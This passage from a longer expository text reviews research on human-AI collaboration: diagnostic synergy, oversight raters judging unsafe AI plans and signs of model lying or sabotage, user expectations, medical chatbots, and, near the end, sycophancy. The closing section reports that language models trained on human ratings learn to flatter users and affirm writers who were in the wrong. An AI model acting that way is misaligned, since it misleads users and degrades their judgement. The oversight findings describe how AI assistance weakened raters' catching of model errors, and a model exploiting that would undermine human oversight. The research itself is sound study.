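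Agreed answers don't always stand. A radiologist may have second thoughts after the program has confirmed her reading, and may then correct a shared error or spoil a shared success. Campagner and colleagues allow for this with a correction term. Let $s$ be the number of agreed right answers she spoils minus the number of agreed wrong answers she repairs. There is synergy if and only if

$$100k - 170(1-f) > s \quad\text{and}\quad 170f - 100(1-k) > s$$

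These conditions simply follow from the definition of synergy. They can't be used to predict whether a new process will succeed, but they show where a failed process got cases wrong.

Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven existing clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The table gives their accuracy figures and the values of $k$ and $f$ calculated from their published counts.

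| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | k | f | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.16 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.41 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.37 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.34 | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.34 | Yes |
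| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.81 | Yes |

The clinicians did better with the AI system than without it in all seven studies, but they did better than the AI system alone in only three. In the other four, the AI system alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and Human Correction did not hold. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". Their explanation is that a strong machine can discourage people from stepping in, so that they rely on it too much and stop catching its errors.

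The counts instead support the explanation that clinicians in the four failures relied too little on the AI system. When it contradicted them, they kept their right answers 85 to 91 per cent of the time but adopted its right answers only 16 to 41 per cent. In the knee study, for example, they corrected 202 of its errors and overrode 238 of its correct answers. More caution towards the machine would probably have made their results worse.

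A more accurate machine is also harder for the pair to outperform. Clinicians treated the advice in almost the same way in the studies of inflammatory lesions and ulcerative colitis, with $f$ at 0.34 in both. In the colitis study, they were already more accurate than the AI system, so a modest amount of good advice was enough to make them more accurate than either had been alone. In the lesions study, they started out less accurate than the AI system, and with similar use of its advice they still got 21 fewer readings right than it did, out of 4,480.

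The pattern comes from seven studies, none of which was designed to test it. The AI system was simulated in all four studies where synergy failed, but was a real product in two of the three where it succeeded, and clinicians may trust simulated and real systems differently. In all seven, clinicians gave their own diagnosis first, which may make people more attached to it. The dominance trap therefore fairly describes where synergy failed, but these data don't show that strong machines make people passive.

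In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians sometimes changed an answer on which they and the machine had agreed. Over 288 readings, they corrected 10 wrong answers this way and spoiled 16 right ones, a net loss of 6. But they resolved so many of their disagreements with the machine correctly that the team still finished 9 points ahead of the better of the two alone.

### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

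If the radiologist resolves disagreements badly, the hospital might consider replacing her judgement with a rule. Under one such rule, which Campagner and colleagues call "diagnostic skepticism", a scan is labelled suspicious only if both the radiologist and the program find it suspicious. On the 1,000 scans, this rule is right on the 650 that both read correctly and on every disputed scan of a healthy patient. If 200 of the 270 disputed scans are healthy, the rule gets 850 right, which is better than the program. If only 80 are healthy, it gets 730 right, which is worse than the radiologist alone.

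*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers a person and a machine who each state how sure they are of every case, as a well-calibrated probability. It proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

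The reason is that calibration constrains each party's probabilities separately and doesn't determine how likely an outcome is given both. Suppose the radiologist gives a 60 per cent chance of a tumour on 100 scans, and 60 of those patients have one. The program gives a 30 per cent chance on 100 scans, and 30 of those patients have one. Twenty scans are in both groups. All 20 of those patients could have tumours, which would leave 40 tumours among the radiologist's other 80 scans and 10 among the program's other 80. Or none of the 20 could have one, which would leave 60 and 30. Both parties are perfectly calibrated in either case, so the two probabilities alone can't determine how a rule should treat the shared scans.

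The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible situation, but a particular hospital is in only one. If most disputed scans in its records were healthy, it can use the "both must agree" rule and expect a gain for as long as that pattern lasts. The radiologist can also use information that neither probability is based on, such as last year's scan. Peng and colleagues identify one form of collaboration that has a guarantee, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. For the radiologist, that would mean accepting the program's answer unless she can see that it has made an obvious mistake, such as marking a shirt button.

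### A theorem that seems to rule out synergy

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a process which selects one of the available answers for each case can never achieve complementarity, however well it selects. The radiologist in the example always gives either her own answer or the program's, so the theorem seems to contradict the claim that she achieves synergy by getting 866 scans right.

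The apparent contradiction comes from two definitions of synergy. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the standard definition, which compares the team's average error with that of the better single party. On the 1,000 scans, that party is the program, with 180 errors. For the theorem, the paper instead takes the better answer on each case before calculating the average. That benchmark is the perfect selector, with 80 errors. A radiologist who gets 866 scans right makes 134 errors, 46 fewer than the program and 54 more than the perfect selector, so she achieves synergy only by the standard definition.

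The theorem follows almost immediately from the stricter definition, because a team that only chooses between the two answers cannot beat a perfect selector, which always chooses the better one. The team has to produce an answer that neither party gave. It can do this with measurements. If the radiologist estimates a nodule at 8 millimetres, the program estimates 12 and the true size is 10, the average is more accurate than either estimate. Yes-or-no questions are much harder. If she puts the chance of a tumour at 60 per cent, the program puts it at 80 and the patient has one, any figure between the two is worse than the program's. Ferrario proves that no such compromise can beat the better of the two estimates under the usual ways of scoring probabilities. A combined figure above 80 per cent could, and it would make sense if the radiologist and the program had different reasons for suspecting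 a tumour.

Ferrario accepts both benchmarks as answers to different questions. A hospital deciding whether to keep the radiologist in the process needs the standard benchmark, because it could let the program decide alone but could never hire a perfect selector. The stricter benchmark is useful afterwards for measuring how many avoidable errors remain.

Even by the standard definition, synergy doesn't prove that a process is good. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two very inaccurate parties can achieve it by being less inaccurate together, and that it ignores the resources needed for the improvement. A radiologist who gets 866 scans right has to read all 1,000 to add 46 correct answers. The count also treats a missed cancer and a needless follow-up as equal, so a hospital should repeat the calculation separately for patients with and without tumours.

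### How much of the opportunity people realise

Shi and colleagues measured opportunity and realised gain on a much larger scale, in a study of human oversight of AI. Their tasks resemble the work of people who check AI systems. Raters answered factual and reasoning questions, judged whether an AI system's plan of action was safe, and looked for signs that a model was lying or sabotaging a task. The study covers 3,957 items from eight datasets, with 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer for each item.

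Without assistance, the raters were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, on 65.3 per cent. Only the raters were right on 12.7 per cent, and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent. A perfect selector would therefore have scored 78.0 per cent. With Google's Gemini in place of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2 per cent and a perfect selector would have scored 76.6 per cent.

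The raters were more useful partners for a model than a second model was. The error correlation between people and a model was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the held-out test items, a perfect selector would have scored 74.9 per cent when choosing between the two models and at least 78.1 per cent when choosing between people and a model.

These figures don't measure how much people could add in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, and rejected several because models already did too well. On one test for hidden flaws in computer code, the model scored 95.8 per cent, which leaves people at most about 4 points to add. The human answers also come from committees of three, and a single rater would probably add less.

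The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave the rater its three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | Three suggestions from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items, without and with assistance | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
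| On items the model gets wrong alone | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| On items the model gets right alone | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

With assistance, raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Sonnet is wrong on 34.7 per cent of the items, so the opportunity, meaning the share of all items that the model gets wrong and the rater gets right, shrinks from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent. This is a bad result for an overseer, whose job is to catch the model's errors. On unsafe plans, for instance, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9 per cent with Gemini's subtasks.

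Details of the sessions may explain this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three suggestions was right, only 11 per cent of raters who picked one of the three chose the right one on a lie-detection dataset, and 16 per cent on a dataset about which of two replies people prefer. Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

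Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also tested each kind of assistance with only one model, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On the two datasets where the models searched the web when answering alone, the assistants had no search. "Items the model gets wrong" therefore refers to the model's answer when working alone, which may differ from the advice a rater saw. The fall in corrections is large and appears with both methods, but it would take a randomised experiment to show that the assistance caused it.

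They also describe two of their own errors that nearly reversed some results. On one dataset, older data gave the unassisted group about seven answers per question and the assisted groups three, which favoured the unassisted group because larger committees vote more accurately. On another, their software discarded 25.8 per cent of the unassisted answers without warning because of how people had typed them, but almost none from the group with Gemini's subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks. Anyone who repeats the calculation should check that every group has the same number of readers and the same share of usable answers.

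Finally, the researchers left the human and model answers unchanged and tried to choose between them automatically, mainly by comparing confidence. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of whichever party did better alone. Better choices could have gained more than 10 points, but the available confidence figures didn't indicate reliably enough who was right.

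### Changing a model's errors by prompting

An easier approach is to ask the model to think differently from people, so that it makes different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026) tried this with forecasts in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They compared GPT-5 with human forecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and on 43 survey experiments whose results people had tried to predict.

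Human and model errors were positively correlated in both, at 0.963 for the events and 0.216 for the surveys. These correlations describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so they are not comparable with the 0.21 for right and wrong answers in the radiology example. Some overlap is unavoidable in forecasting, because when something surprising happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The ForecastBench figure needs careful interpretation, because the raw human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514. Always answering "50 per cent" on ordinary yes-or-no questions would give an error of 0.25.

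Byun and Wilder ask when a person who doesn't know how good a model is can use its forecast and be certain to do better than she would alone. This guarantees augmentation, but she may still do worse than the model would alone. If her errors and the model's are negatively correlated, she needs to believe only that the model is somewhat informative. She can then adjust her own forecast slightly toward whatever is new in the model's, and this will help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, part of what looks like confirmation is a shared mistake. The stronger the correlation, the more informative the model or the less accurate the person must be to guarantee an improvement.

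This difficulty arises because the person doesn't know exactly how the model's forecasts relate to hers and to the truth. In the same analysis, a person who does know this can benefit from any new information in the forecasts, whatever the correlation. A hospital that has sorted 1,000 scans into four groups has much of this knowledge, but a forecaster who asks a new model about a new kind of event has almost none.

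The researchers tried to make the errors diverge with prompts that told the model to predict and correct human mistakes, argue against the expected view, depart from its first line of reasoning, or focus on different information. Several prompts changed the correlation, but only telling the model to be contrarian made it negative, and only on the surveys, where it fell from 0.216 to −0.338. On ForecastBench the same prompt lowered the correlation from 0.963 to 0.498, and the combined forecast barely improved.

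The contrarian prompt raised the model's average squared error in forecasting the surveys on its own from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the error of the combined human and model forecasts fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the adjusted human forecasts alone. The gain is small, but it means that a buyer who compares two programs only by their individual accuracy may choose the one that works less well in combination with a person.

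## What users expect of the machine and what they fail to tell it

When the radiologist and the program disagree, she can outperform both the program and her own unaided judgment only if she has some idea of when the program is likely to be wrong. She usually gets this idea from seeing the program succeed or fail on a small number of scans, and she decides which answers to override by generalizing from those scans to the rest.

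### Inferring the rest from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the human generalisation function. It gives the probability $b(x \mid x', f)$ that a person assigns to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly, after seeing how it answered another question $x'$. People routinely judge one another this way. They would assume that someone who can do university physics can also do school arithmetic, but would conclude nothing about that person's knowledge of Japanese literature.

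People may carry this habit over to machines for several reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that AI systems use natural language, perform tasks that people usually perform, and are described in human terms.

Vafa and his co-authors measured the function by asking people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showing them the model's answer to a different question and letting them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, so the researchers searched for pairs that would. The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the survey could tell which was which about 81 per cent of the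 time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

Some of these inferences were mistaken. People who saw the model Llama-2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong.

A more capable model can therefore do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen A fail at calculus gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. If she has seen B solve a multivariable problem, she may give it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right. Vafa and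 colleagues count this as worse performance because B answers a smaller share of its questions correctly. But B also gives her 100 more right answers, along with 100 wrong ones. She is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is often true in medicine.

The researchers then scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched the models' successes and failures. They varied how sure a user has to be before using a model.

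| Certainty the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score for a relaxed user and the worst for the strictest one, though in the strictest case it was only 0.013 below the best. In that last column a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions that the model got wrong. They gave every model a little over a 60 per cent chance on those questions. Because of the scaling, making fewer mistakes doesn't improve a model's score in that column. The figures do support the conclusion that people couldn't foresee the errors of the strongest model any better than those of the weakest. All eight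 models are now obsolete, and the expectations in the scores are predictions from the survey rather than the choices of actual users.

### Why errors on easy tasks count for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest how people draw these conclusions. Among people, failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils fail 1 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones, while weak pupils fail 10 per cent of easy questions and 70 per cent of hard ones. The chance that the new pupil is strong drops from 50 to 9 per cent if he fails an easy question, but only to 36 per cent if he fails a hard one.

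The teacher's reasoning is correct, but it relies on knowing which questions are easy for the pupil. With a machine, people fill this gap with what is easy for themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a mixture:

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here $\delta_H$ is how hard the task is for people, $\delta_A$ is how hard it is for the AI system, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of "human projection". At $\lambda = 1$, the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the machine.

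To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, and ordinary adults got 67 per cent. Adults did much better on some questions than on others, but ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions no matter how hard they were for people. Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. As the questions got harder for people, predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person, when they should hardly have fallen at all. As the theory predicts, participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one.

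A further experiment showed how this can lead people to delegate badly. For each of 60 questions, 117 participants chose whether to delegate it to a person or to the AI system, and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The person answered 78 per cent of the easy questions correctly and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI system answered 66 per cent of each correctly. The best policy was therefore to give the easy questions to the person and the hard ones to the AI system, which gives 72 per cent right overall, compared with 66 per cent for giving everything to the AI system. Yet when the AI system had a name, typed out its answers and was described in active sentences, 34 per cent of participants were giving it everything by the end. When the researchers removed these human features and presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did so, and the share who split the work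 correctly rose from 55 to 73 per cent.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to guess scores in trivia quizzes on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Without feedback, participants expected an AI system to beat their own score by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI system's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than another person's, although the researchers had matched the AI systems to real people topic by topic. Feedback on 16 quizzes reduced these errors but did not remove them. People who think a machine has one general level of ability have little reason to split the work with it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people also tend to assume machines resemble people when predicting a machine's choices.

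Strange errors can also put people off a machine that works well. Dewey is a chatbot that answers parents' questions on a parenting website, usually well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real failures, all equally useless but some more understandable than others. If somebody asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is more understandable than advice on baby food, because it is at least about car seats. Of those who saw the understandable failures, 49 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the strange ones. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3 per cent) and 6 in the second (1.3 per cent) then used the chatbot, so the effect on choosing the link is the more reliable finding.

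### An experiment in which easy errors mattered little

If people always penalized AI errors more on easy tasks than on hard ones, this would be a lasting problem for systems that fail at some easy tasks but succeed at harder ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find a larger penalty for errors on easy tasks, but they did not.

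Their 577 American participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions, ranging from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with a fork. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions, in which the tool made one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from instructions they wrote themselves. A successful diagram earned them 50 cents. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Participants did best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them, because their bid affected whether they bought it but not what they paid.

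| Errors seen out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors lowered the bids, as expected. Bids equal to the success rate times 50 cents (the last column) would have fallen by 20 cents, but the actual bids fell by only 6. One reason may be that participants also doubted their own ability to write the instructions.

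The kind of error made almost no difference to bids. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard ones. After adjustment and rounding, the estimated difference was 1 cent, with a standard error of 1 cent. That result is hard to reconcile with a penalty of 5 cents, about the smallest difference the study was planned to detect, but it is consistent with a penalty of 2 cents. Easy errors did lower participants' general expectations of AI on a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

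The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Dreyfuss and Raux mostly asked what people believed, while Anthis et al. measured what people would pay, which can stay the same while beliefs shift. The average bid may also hide some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and these changes would partly cancel in an average across both kinds.

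Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of the frontier, the boundary between what a tool can and cannot do. The frontier is aligned if it lies where the user expected, and clear if the user is sure where it lies. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know it can do arithmetic and nothing else. In the experiment, errors on simple diagrams ran against expectations but formed a pattern that was easy to spot, so the frontier may have been equally clear in all conditions. If this is right, a hospital needs a program whose failures radiologists can learn to recognise, such as errors on all scans from one old machine, even if people would not fail on the same scans. The researchers have not yet tested this idea by scattering the errors at random, which would make the frontier unclear while keeping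 the number of errors the same.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theoretical account of why it helps users to know where a model is reliable. He compares a model's abilities to a bridge whose pylons are the things it has learned. The longer the span between two pylons, the less safe it is. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span under her feet is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. If she can tolerate only 6 metres, she should refuse to cross, although the published average looks safe. If she can see the pylons, she can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but she still spends 80 per cent of her walk on the longer ones. Gans assumes that a user's tasks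 fall evenly along the bridge, whereas a radiologist whose patients resemble those in the training data would meet fewer gaps.

### Consultants and programmers

Skilled professionals also misjudge which tasks AI can do well. In a field experiment circulated as a working paper in 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in 2026, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. The working paper reported that, on a set of tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster. The researchers also chose one business problem that the model tended to get wrong, and on that problem consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Gans notes that this problem looked similar to the tasks GPT-4 helped with. GPT-4 is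 long out of date, and a current model might solve that problem, but the consultants' difficulty was recognising which kind of task they had.

People may not know whether a machine has helped them, even after the work is done. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, but the tools increased it by 19 per cent. Afterwards, the programmers still believed the tools had cut it by 20 per cent.

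The slowdown may well be over. In early 2026, METR reported on a second round of the experiment, with estimated time savings of roughly 18 per cent for programmers from the first trial and 4 per cent for new recruits. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR also considered them unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and held back the ones where they expected it to help most, which would make the savings look too small. It thought the tools had probably become more useful since the first trial. These later results do not change the error in the programmers' own estimates from 2025, which were off by about 39 percentage points.

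People who use ChatGPT on tests of logical reasoning show similar overconfidence. They score higher than people working alone but overestimate their success by a significant margin, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025). A manager who wants to know whether a tool saves time should therefore time some tasks with it and some without it.

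### Working out what to ask and what to mention

A radiologist's program needs only an image from her, whereas a chatbot depends on what the user types. Even a user with accurate expectations can therefore get poor answers by leaving out relevant information.

Users receive little guidance on how to write requests. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people, recruited at a university, use Microsoft's Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Almost all had a method for writing requests, but the methods contradicted one another. Some gave as much detail as possible because they believed a detailed request produces a detailed answer. Others kept requests short because they believed the system misses details in long ones. They picked up these ideas through trial and error, from friends and on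 social media, and none mentioned any guidance from the developer. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording.

Several participants complained that they had to give Copilot every detail, whereas TikTok had inferred which places they liked from what they watched. People used to services that learn in the background may not realise that a chatbot can't take account of a fact they haven't typed.

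They also expected too much of the links that Copilot gave as sources. Many were satisfied that a link was there and saw no need to open it. One participant who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme did open a link, and found a training course on talking to people in distress that uses "sage and thyme" as a memory aid.

A study of twenty people, mostly young women, can't show how common any of this is. But a larger study also suggests that people put little effort into the exchange. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a report from a Finnish research institute, describes experiments in which about 500 people solved problems from the American law school admission test. Half of the people used AI. Most of them rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and they often just copied the question in. This may work for exam questions, which are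 already complete, but a patient describing her own illness has to write the question herself.

### Chatbots and the public's medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens in that case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

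The Oxford-led team then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. This gave 600 responses per group.

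The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models, and searched the conversations for every condition a model mentioned. Together, these checks can show at which step the right answer was lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
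| The user's final answer includes one | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| The model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| The user picks the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots therefore did not improve on what people already do at home. People in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

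On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when they had the whole scenario and in about 69 per cent when they relied on what a user told them. To explain the drop, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One user seems to have withheld a symptom on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

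The models made errors of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two cases, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details, so giving a model more information does not always improve its advice.

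An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. A user who copied down everything the model suggested would have included a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time, twice as often as users actually did. Users had a hard choice to make, although the result looks like under-reliance. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, barely better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. When the researchers asked for reasons, one user replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

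Developers commonly test medical chatbots with exam questions or simulated patients, which are cheaper than tests with real users, but neither method would have revealed the problem. On 236 exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually reached the pass mark of 60 per cent, but in several cases they scored above 80 per cent where users succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. Simulated patients, played by a second language model, named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

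Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their numbers may not apply to later models, which may be better at asking patients about missing symptoms. The participants had no symptoms themselves and were paid £2.25 to work from a written description. A real patient would care more about the result and could check how she felt when the model asked, but she would also be frightened and would have no list of relevant facts to consult. The researchers say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or merely widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it. Anyone deploying a newer model can repeat the experiment's comparison of the two.

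### A procedure for finding out what users expect

A hospital or company can combine these methods in a short exercise before it introduces a system. The exercise needs a set of cases with known answers, the machine's results on them, and perhaps a dozen future users.

1. Sort the cases into groups that users would recognise, such as the type of scanner or the part of the body, and work out the machine's success rate in each group.
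2. Before users see any results, ask how many out of 20 cases in each group the machine will get right, and how many they would get right themselves. Kelly and colleagues asked for scores in this form and paid a bonus for accurate guesses, which gives people a reason to think about them.
3. Show each user one success or failure and ask again about a different group. This reveals which conclusions people draw from a single case, as in the survey by Vafa and colleagues.
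4. Compare expected and actual results group by group, since a correct average can conceal a large error. Suppose that 800 of the hospital's 1,000 scans come from its main scanner and 200 from an old portable one. The program is right on 700 of the first and 120 of the second, or 820 in all. If radiologists expect 17 out of 20 on the main scanner and 16 out of 20 on the portable one, their overall expectation is 84 per cent, close to the actual 82. But on the portable scanner they expect 80 per cent and the program achieves 60.
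5. If users have to describe the case to the machine, watch them work through several cases from start to finish. For each one, record which relevant facts they knew but left out, whether the machine's reply contained the right answer, and whether that answer reached the final decision. Missing facts call for a form or for questions from the machine, while right answers that users pass over call for a clearer reply.
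6. Tell users about the groups in which they were furthest out, and repeat the exercise with new cases. Do so again whenever the developer updates the machine, because an update can move the frontier without anyone noticing.

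## Where the machine's aims differ from the user's

A user may know a machine's weaknesses, give it every relevant fact and still get advice that serves her badly, because the developer trained it for a different goal. Here, a machine's "aim" means the objective its developer trained it on and the tendencies that training produced, whether or not the machine has any inner wishes.

### Models that learn to agree

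After a language model has learned from text, its developer usually has people rate or compare its answers, then adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much or flattering them.

An adviser that agrees too readily no longer gives an independent second opinion. The scan-reading program receives only an image, so it can't copy the radiologist. If it saw her reading first and switched to her answer in some of the 270 cases where the two would otherwise disagree, its answers in those cases would no longer be independent.

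| Share of disagreements in which the program switches | Scans on which they agree | Agreed answers that are right | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 89% | 92% |
| Half | 865 | 81% | 83.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 75% | 75% |

When the program switches more often, it confirms her reading more often, but each confirmation is weaker evidence that she is right. In the last row, she is right exactly as often when the program agrees with her as she is without the program, so its agreement gives her no information.

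Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this behaviour is in personal advice. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of cases. In one example, reported by The Decoder, the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

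That set was chosen so that the human approval rate would be zero, which exaggerates the contrast. On ordinary requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was still 48 per cent higher than human advisers'.

### What agreement does to the user's judgement

Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments on American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do or not to endorse them. The table shows how much the approving version changed average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

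| | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
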